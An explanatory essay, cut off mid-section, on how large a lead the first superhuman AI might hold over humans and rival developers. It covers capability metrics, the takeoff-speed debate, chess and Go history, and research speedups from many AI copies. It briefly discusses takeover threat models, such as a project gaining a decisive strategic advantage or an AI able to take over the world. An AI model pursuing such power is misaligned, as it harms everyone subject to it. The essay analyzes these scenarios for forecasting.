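# How large a lead the first superhuman AI will have over the best humans and over rival developers

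## What do "slightly smarter" and "ahead" mean, and how can they be measured?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts, either in one domain, such as chess, or at nearly all cognitive tasks. The narrow kind has existed for decades, but the broad kind does not exist yet, and people who expect it disagree about how it will compare with the best humans and with rival developers' systems when it first appears.

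That disagreement covers two questions. The first is how much better the AI performs than the best people at the same task, which is its margin over humans. The second is how long a rival developer needs to reach the leader's current level, which is the lead.

How far ahead the first superhuman AI will be depends on whether it is compared with humans or with rival developers' AIs. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that is only slightly better at theoretical chemistry than the best living chemists, but uses a training method that nobody else has thought of. If competitors need three years to discover the method, the AI has a small lead over humans and a long lead over rivals. Suppose instead that the AI is far better than every human chemist, but the method follows from published work and four other companies own the same hardware. Those companies might match it in five weeks, despite its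 large lead over humans.

### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom

A claim that an AI is superhuman is incomplete until it names the tasks and the people it is compared with. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, used the word in his GPT-4-era essay *Superhuman?* to mean better than most humans or even most experts, which is a much lower bar than beating the best expert. GPT-4's results on the US bar exam show how much the choice of comparison group matters. OpenAI reported that the model scored at the 90th percentile. Mollick writes that a later re-examination put it, given the right prompting, at the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam and the 48th of those who passed. The exam is not a suitable way to rank the model against the best lawyers in the country.

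*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints a collection of other definitions that set the bar very high. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Another definition requires an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Under both, the first superintelligence would be much smarter than people by definition. "Superhuman" is more useful here because it leaves the size of the margin open.

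The unevenness of AI ability is a bigger problem than the wording of definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human, and says the first such system will already be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are. For example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring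 philosophical arguments.

The date of "the first superhuman AI" depends heavily on the definition. A definition based on coding gives an earlier date than one based on nearly all tasks, which isn't met until AI's weakest skills surpass those of the best humans. Its strongest skills keep improving in the meantime. If progress stays as uneven as it has been, the first AI to beat the best humans at nearly everything will be slightly better than them at the last skill it masters and far better at the first ones. A single figure for its margin would hide this variation.

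### Lead in time and gap in capability

"Ahead" is similarly ambiguous, because a lead can be measured in capability or in time. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date, and a developer behind it trails by some amount of each.

Suppose the leader's system scores 160 on an imaginary scale, the follower's scores 154, and both gain one point a month. The capability gap, the difference between what the two systems can do on the same date, is six points. The lead is six months, because the follower needs that long to reach 160. The follower's lag is also six months, because the leader reached 154 six months ago. While the pace stays constant, the gap equals the pace multiplied by the lead.

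The conversion no longer holds when the pace changes. If both developers have been gaining three points a month instead of one, a six-month lead is worth 18 points, so the gap in capability can triple while the gap in time stays the same. The lag and the lead can also differ. If only the follower speeds up, to two points a month, it will reach 160 in three months, so the lead is three months. Its lag is still six months, because the frontier stood at 154 six months ago. Lags are easier to establish because they depend only on past results, but they predict the lead only if the follower gains the same points as fast as the leader did.

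### Elo ratings

Putting numbers on any of this requires a scale. The oldest of those in common use comes from chess. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, summarizes a player's results against other rated players, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score when they meet:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Under the Elo formula, two players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%, counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point advantage raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, and a 400-point advantage raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. For the same reason, a rating of 2,800 does not mean a player is twice as good as one rated 1,400.

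The same arithmetic works for any contest. Mollick describes a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings. In a sample of ten models, he found that the ratings correlated at 0.89 with scores on a broad knowledge test, which suggests that these two quite different measures reflect some common ability.

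An Elo gap measures only how well one player is expected to score against another. An 800-point advantage means an expected score of 99%, whether the stronger player finds moves too deep for any opponent to follow or merely avoids the one serious mistake that the opponent makes in almost every game. People who hear that a program is hundreds of points above the world champion tend to picture the first case, but they can't infer that from the rating gap alone.

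### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests of AI models, called benchmarks, stop distinguishing strong models once they all score near 100%, and weak models all score near zero on the harder tests that replace them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams.

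Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score of the model on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The same improvement in capability can raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

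Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, with a range of uncertainty for each, rather than setting the difficulties by hand. A model needs at least four scores in the informative middle range to get a rating. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. For example, stretching every C and D by the same factor and shrinking the slopes to match leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the zero point and unit by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI warns that a value is meaningful only in comparison with those of other models.

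### Time horizons

METR measures AI ability in a more familiar unit, human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure METR used until its November 2026 update. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, asks them to finish as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the task's length. Each AI model then attempts every task six times.

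Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α reflects the ability of the model and β is the rate at which success falls off. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. There the log-odds are zero, so t = 2^(α/β). GPT-4 comes out at about four minutes. By November 2026, as Kinniment and colleagues reported, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

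A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take people 27 hours. Models usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

Measured horizon lengths are also rough. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons vary much more between domains, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. Horizons on real work may differ from those on test tasks by a similar factor. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were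 33 times OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

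### Why no scale shows the distance to the best human

None of the three measures can show how far an AI is above the best human. Elo comes closest, since people and programs can play each other, but it covers one game at a time and gives only a win rate. ECI doesn't include humans, because Epoch AI fits it only to models' scores. Adding people would be awkward because many find simple visual puzzles easy and doctoral-level science questions impossible, while some models show the reverse pattern. A single scale cannot rank such a person and such a model correctly on both tests.

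Time horizons are based on how long tasks take human professionals, so they don't directly compare an AI with the best humans. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at the leading AI companies, would be faster than the professionals it timed. If the best engineer works four times as fast, a 27-hour task would take that person less than seven hours. Even with better recruits, time horizons could not measure an AI's performance on tasks that no human can complete, because those tasks have no human completion time.

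Even between two AI models, the size of a difference depends on the scale. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would amount to four doublings. Their index scores of 130 and 150 might suggest that GPT-5 is about 15% better, while four doublings might suggest that it is 16 times better, but neither figure measures an amount of intelligence. Epoch AI says its scale is linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but this assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. METR's time-horizon scale assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption when they reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between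 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The Legg-Hutter score, a proposed absolute measure, defines intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks. No one can run that test on a person or a machine.

Measuring a lead in time mostly avoids these difficulties. The lead is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level, so finding it requires only a scale that ranks systems correctly, even if the distances on that scale are distorted. Claims about who is ahead, and by how many months, can therefore rest on firmer evidence than claims about how much smarter one system is than another. For the margin over humans, the best available substitutes are measures on specific tasks, either how often the AI beats the best person or how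 much sooner it gets the same result.

### Two traditional positions

The debate predates the measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest ability to far beyond any human so quickly that one project leaves everyone else behind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also took this possibility seriously and asked whether the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

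The economist Robin Hanson argued the other side in a long exchange with Yudkowsky in 2008. He expects progress to come from many separate innovations, spread over many organizations that trade with and copy one another, so that no single team gets ahead of the world economy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects gradual and widely shared progress, with slightly weaker systems already in use before any breakthrough.

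The two camps partly agree. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Each camp also tends to pair a large margin over humans with a long lead over rivals, or a small margin with a short lead, though the chemistry examples show that the margin doesn't logically determine the lead. On Christiano's view, however, whether the leading developer gains a decisive advantage depends a good deal on how abruptly AI passes the human level.

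## Does AI pass the human level in small steps or in one large one?

Yudkowsky's case that AI will pass the human level abruptly starts from a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Most people, he says, picture intelligence as a line from a "village idiot" to Einstein. He redraws the line with a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left and a long empty stretch on the right, which puts the two humans at almost the same point.

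Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the genetic differences between them make only small adjustments to the same design. If developers advance AI by improving its design, nearly all of their work comes before it reaches the village idiot's level, and getting from there to Einstein's should take very little time. Yudkowsky also sees no reason for progress to stop at Einstein. He regards the human brain as poorly suited to science, because evolution shaped it for hunting and for disputes over meat, and it struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers.

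Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, but the two may also have been measuring distance differently. The drawing shows how much brain designs differ, while a forecast has to estimate how many years of research separate them. Two designs can be very similar even though nobody knows which adjustments would turn one into the other.

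### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. He applies this to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Before anyone has an extraordinarily capable AI, someone will have a slightly less capable one that is already transforming the economy. Investors have a strong reason to fund this earlier AI. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would have bought one that could only transform the world, and it would have earned enormous profits for those six months.

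Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

Yudkowsky grants that the first superhuman AI will have a weaker predecessor, but an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas might have far less than 95% of the effect of one with all 20. Similarly, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of material almost sustained one, but it was useless as a source of power. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. If k is 0.999, one neutron leads to about a thousand in total before the reaction dies out, but if k is 1.001, the number grows until something stops it.

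Both men can therefore accept that progress is continuous in some underlying quantity. They disagree about how much time passes between the powerful system and its predecessor, and about how much that predecessor can do.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split a few million years ago, which gave natural selection time for only a modest number of genetic changes. Yet the human brain, which evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, which chimpanzees cannot do. Yudkowsky infers that a small design change can sometimes bring a wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

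Christiano replies that natural selection hardly favoured technology or passing on knowledge in chimpanzees. Simple changes that would have made them much better at both could therefore go unused for millions of years, and when selection did start to favour those abilities, they improved quickly. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects them to find the simple improvements early, while the systems are still weak.

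This answer depends on two claims, and AI researcher Richard Ngo examines both in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gives 50% confidence to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gives 30% to the second, that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He calls these numbers very rough.

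On the first claim, Ngo asks why other animals lack anything like human culture. He assigns 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour culture, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex for other animals to acquire. He assigns the other 40% to culture being of little use until a species has good enough general and social skills. This last explanation would produce an abrupt rise in culture even if selection improved memory and attention at a steady pace. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of copying lasts 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% increases the length to 100.

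As for the second claim, AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. The field turned away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such networks. Ngo adds that growing computing power can make a late discovery more disruptive. If an idea becomes more valuable with more computing power, finding it ten years later will produce a larger jump.

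Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the analogy with human evolution for another reason. For most of evolutionary history, almost everything an animal learned in its lifetime died with it. Culture let humans pass on what they learned, and their abilities rose sharply because so much learning had previously been lost. AI training has no comparable loss to fix, since developers already keep what a model learns and build on it.

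Pope's argument weakens the case for a repeat of the human jump, but it can't rule out a jump with some other cause. The chimpanzee example shows that a jump is possible. Because it covers only one species, it can't show how common jumps are.

### How often technologies jump

Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump by how many years earlier the new value arrived than past growth would have predicted. For example, if a measure had been growing by two a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years' progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

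AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 contained one equal to more than a hundred. Many of these jumps depend on patchy early records, though. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century of progress that clearly broke from a well-established trend. Those events affected 12 of the 38 trends (32%), and such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. Both percentages are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends where they expected to find jumps.

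Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a technology advancing in one large step. Before them, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists several possible reasons for the jump, including newly discovered physics, a sudden increase in spending and a mechanism that needs a critical mass of material to work at all.

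The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, caused a jump in the record speed for crossing the ocean, even though aircraft speed and range had both improved gradually. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster for 16 years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross. By the time their range was long enough, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners.

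AI could pass the human level suddenly on any measure that counts only complete successes, such as doing a whole job without help. A model might improve for years at every part of the job but one, and its score would jump only when it learned the last part. Its usefulness may still grow gradually. Ngo points out that people can fill in for the skills an AI lacks, so it can be worth a lot before it masters the whole job.

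The collection included two AI trends, and neither contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One trend was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the modern AI boom, won that contest in 2012, but its result could be compared with only two earlier years.

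A ten-year threshold is also far too high to detect most jumps that would matter in AI today. At recent rates, ten years of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be about 150 points, while the gap between GPT-4 in 2023 and the best public model of April 2026 is about 35. A developer could jump a full year ahead of its rivals and still fall well below the threshold. The historical record therefore makes a jump on the scale of nuclear weapons look unlikely, but it is little evidence about jumps of a few months or a year.

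### How long the crossings took

AI Impacts has also tested Yudkowsky's claim more directly, by measuring how long AI took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. In chess it took about 49 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020). What was probably the first complete chess program played at around 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner, in 1957, and programs passed the highest human rating in 2006. In Go it took more than 30 years (AI Impacts, 2020). In image classification, AI took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

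The chess result is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's drawing. Programs reached the bottom of the human range almost as soon as they could play at all, then took half a century to cross it. The starting date is uncertain because the early ratings come from graphs without clear sources. A beginner is also a very low bar, so it helps to look at the gap between 2200, roughly where professional play begins, and the human record of 2882. At the pace programs improved between 1984 and 2006, crossing those 682 points takes about 12 years, which is still a long time.

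A defender of Yudkowsky could answer, perhaps rightly, that chess is one narrow skill and his drawing is about general intelligence, but would still have to explain why humans vary widely in so many skills. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) goes through several. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data.

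Grace attributes differences in human ability to harmful mutations, which keep arising and make some brains work worse than others. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. People could therefore differ a great deal in ability even though better brains are hard to build. Alexander thinks this leaves too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

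He also considers whether human brains are bad at chess. The brain solves hard problems of motion whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares the brain to a powerful computer locked so that it runs only Minecraft, whose owner has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. If people play chess through this sort of clumsy emulation, the worst players may be about as bad as possible, and the best may be those who get around the emulation. Driving is a problem for this idea because it uses abilities that the brain evolved for, yet by 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

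Perhaps an AI in the human range is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and its average happens to fall within that range. Alexander found it surprising that this would happen so often. One reader commented that people hold contests between humans and computers only at tasks where both have a chance of winning, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

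Finally, Alexander suggests that Hofstadter was right and the range of human intelligence really is enormous. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's. If the human range is enormous, AI progressing at an even pace would take a long time to get from an average person to Einstein. But a range that wide would also mean that evolution stretched intelligence a very long way in a very short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make larger.

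Nine years later, the uneven-abilities explanation looks strongest, because current models clearly show the pattern it describes. It also greatly weakens the case made by the original drawing, because if AI reaches the human level one ability at a time, there is no single point on a line where it passes the village idiot and then Einstein.

### Chess and Go

AI passed the human level very differently in the two games where this is best documented. In chess, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Kasparov's rating at the time as 2795. Deep Blue's 58% score implies an advantage of about 58 Elo points, but six games are too few to be sure it was the stronger player. AI Impacts therefore dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was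 Kasparov's 2851. That 51-point lead gives Rybka an expected score of 57%.

The rate of progress changed little when chess programs passed the human record. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* records that the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated 1631 in 1984, so programs gained about 58 points a year before reaching the human record. They gained about 47 a year over the next 14 years and reached 3558 in 2020. Against Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest any human has achieved, that rating implies an expected score of 98%. Programs earn these ratings mostly against one another, so the comparison with people is approximate, but the trend is clear enough to show that programs were only slightly better than the best human for years.

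Go programs had also improved gradually for decades, until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. Alexander notes that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan et al., 2017) rated successive versions of AlphaGo on one Elo scale.

| Version | Results | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 | 3,144 |
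| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60–0 online against top professionals around New Year 2017, and 3–0 against the world number one, Ke Jie, that May | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 in 2017 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to an advantage of about 240 Elo points, though five games leave a great deal of uncertainty. That would put Lee near 3,500 on this scale. Ten months later AlphaGo Master was about 1,360 points above him, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to win around one game in 2,500. The figure may be inflated, since it depends on games between related programs, but Master's 60 straight wins against leading professionals also suggest a large lead. AlphaGo took less than a year to exceed the margin that chess programs built up over 14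 years.

AlphaGo's gains did not come from more hardware. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics chips spread over many machines, while Master and Zero each ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialized processors. One of Alexander's readers suggests that chess programs improved more steadily because the early ones searched through possible moves and replies. The number of these grows exponentially with depth, so exponentially faster computers produced only a steady gain in strength. AlphaGo, by contrast, had learned which moves were worth considering.

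In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that DeepMind then used a more general form of the same algorithm, AlphaZero, to dominate chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. They present this as one of several insights that opened up a whole field, and allow that AI might cross the next threshold quietly. But the new method improved on the record much less in chess, where conventional programs were already strong, than in Go, where they had been weak. AlphaZero's chess rating in 2017 was just under 3500, and conventional programs had reached 3529 by 2019.

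### The size of one step in 2026

Language models now improve through frequent releases, and Epoch AI's index scores show how big a typical step is. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, 2026, scored 157.9, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 seven weeks later. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, so seven weeks of ordinary progress would have added two points. The actual gain of 3.4 points equals nearly twelve weeks of progress at that rate, which put the new model about a month ahead of the trend.

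Even that month is doubtful, because Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models mostly overlap. The range is 155.4 to 165.5 for the older model and 158.4 to 170.3 for the newer one.

Whether 3.4 points is a small step also depends on the task. By the index's formula, the gain should raise a model's score on the WeirdML benchmark from 74% to 79%, and on ARC-AGI from 94% to 97%. The ARC-AGI gain is smaller in percentage points, but it halves the number of failures. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the opposite case of a test of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all would be transformative and raising the success rate after that would matter much less.

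Some steps are clearly larger than others. Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws.

Changes of pace may matter more than single steps. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Grace noticed the same thing in older technologies. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of a new class of materials in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. What looked like a leap was the start of faster progress. When progress speeds up in this way, AI still improves in small steps but spends less time at each level, including the human one.

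### The human level in 2026

AI is now gradually passing the human level in software work. The 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November followed a series of doublings, which now take about 3.6 months each. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold every year without a large jump in any one release. A model that keeps to the trend and appears seven weeks after its predecessor has a horizon only about 36% longer.

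The trend could still be somewhat off, because ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR's stronger human testers worked on the harder tasks, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

AI has progressed faster still in mathematics. In 2025 Epoch AI brought about forty exceptional students and specialists to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and split them into eight teams. The teams had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, which was fewer than the best team solved, and each problem it solved was also solved by at least one team. Its lead over the average team was less than one problem, and most of the teams were short of experts in some of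 the fields the problems came from.

A year later AI settled questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra. In December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

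The AI did what no human had managed on those problems. How far this puts it above the best mathematicians is harder to judge, because the news covers successes and nobody publishes a full list of the problems models have tried and failed to solve. P versus NP, the best-known question in theoretical computer science, remains open.

Judging by the solutions, the AI was well ahead at discovery, but human experts could follow and improve its results. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. People could understand it but had failed to find it. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Researchers posted simpler proofs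 within days, as Lance Fortnow recorded in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The same generation of models still does badly at work that many researchers would call routine, such as METR's task of designing a useful evaluation. Newsroom America gives a likely reason. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer at once, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to show.

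Ordinary work inside companies falls between the two. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

AI's margin over humans in 2026 depends on the domain, and whether a computer can check the answer explains much of the difference. The margin is very large in Go and chess and slight on METR's coding tasks. In mathematics it is large on some problems and unmeasured on the rest. In research judgment, humans are still ahead. Christiano's view that AI improves in small steps is better supported, since the strongest systems in all these fields had slightly weaker predecessors, usually from within the previous year or so. But Yudkowsky's view that AI would spend only a short time at the human level fits Go and recent mathematics much better than chess.

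AI could still pass the human level in one large step even if its research judgment improves gradually, as the range of aircraft did before the first transatlantic flight. The first AI with enough judgment to run a research project alone might outdo the best human scientists by a wide margin, because it would also have all the skills in which AI had already surpassed them.

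## How much could an AI do if it were only slightly better than the best humans?

A developer that trains an AI slightly better than the best human scientist can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Each new copy needs only more hardware, whereas training another human expert takes decades. Thousands of copies together could therefore do far more than any human team, even if each one is only slightly better than the best human.

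Speed adds to the advantage of having many copies. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person can do three months of desk research in three days. It also needs no rest, so it can work all 168 hours in a week, 4.2 times the 40 or so that a full-time employee works. Copies might also cooperate better than people do if they could pass their internal states directly to one another instead of putting everything into words.

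### Thirty thousand experts

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives an example of 30,000 AIs that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast as a human. Together they would do as much thinking as 900,000 experts. For a company that previously had 1,000 human researchers of the same ability, that would be 900 times as much thinking as before.

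Its research wouldn't go 900 times as fast, though. For research on AI software, the two authors use a standard economic model. At a given level of software,

pace of progress ∝ (N^λ × v)^α × C^(1−α)

where N is the number of researchers, v is their thinking speed and C is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 because people who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. The exponent α is the weight of thinking as against experiments. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5.

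With these values, having 30 times as many researchers increases effective labour by a factor of only 30^0.6, or 7.7. Thinking 30 times as fast counts in full, so the total increase is 7.7 × 30, or 231-fold instead of 900-fold. This is equivalent to the company's original 1,000 researchers thinking 231 times as fast. But its computing power for experiments hasn't grown, so with α at 0.5, software research speeds up only by the square root of 231, or about 15 times.

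By the same formula, faster thinking raises the pace much more than extra researchers do. Having 900 times as many researchers at human speed would multiply the pace by less than 8, while having the original 1,000 think 900 times as fast would multiply it by 30. The exponents are uncertain, and across the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by between 1.7 and 7.7.

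The formula has no term for ability, because Davidson and Houlden assume that each AI is only as good as the person it replaces. The whole 15-fold gain comes from the number of copies and their speed. An AI no better than the best humans, or even slightly worse, could still speed up this kind of research a great deal.

### Greenblatt's conversion

Forecasters often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has risen tenfold. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, converts such gains into increases in the number, speed and quality of AI workers, starting from the point where AI can do nearly all AI research by itself.

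| | When AI research is fully automated | Effect of each tenfold rise in effective compute | After a million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3 times as many | About 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a human | 50 times | 1.25 times as fast | About 200 times |
| Quality at AI research | About the 10th-best human | Rank improves 20-fold | Like the best person from ten million Earths |

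Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of a million researchers at the start and four billion at the end. Davidson and Houlden borrow the same conversion to turn their 30,000 experts into 30 million AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human and far more capable than the best human.

Greenblatt makes clear that nearly every number in the table is a guess. He gets the starting speed by multiplying factors of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching to cheaper, faster models where they suffice. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50, partly because he worries that 60 is too high. He also speculates that developers could get the three improvements in these proportions.

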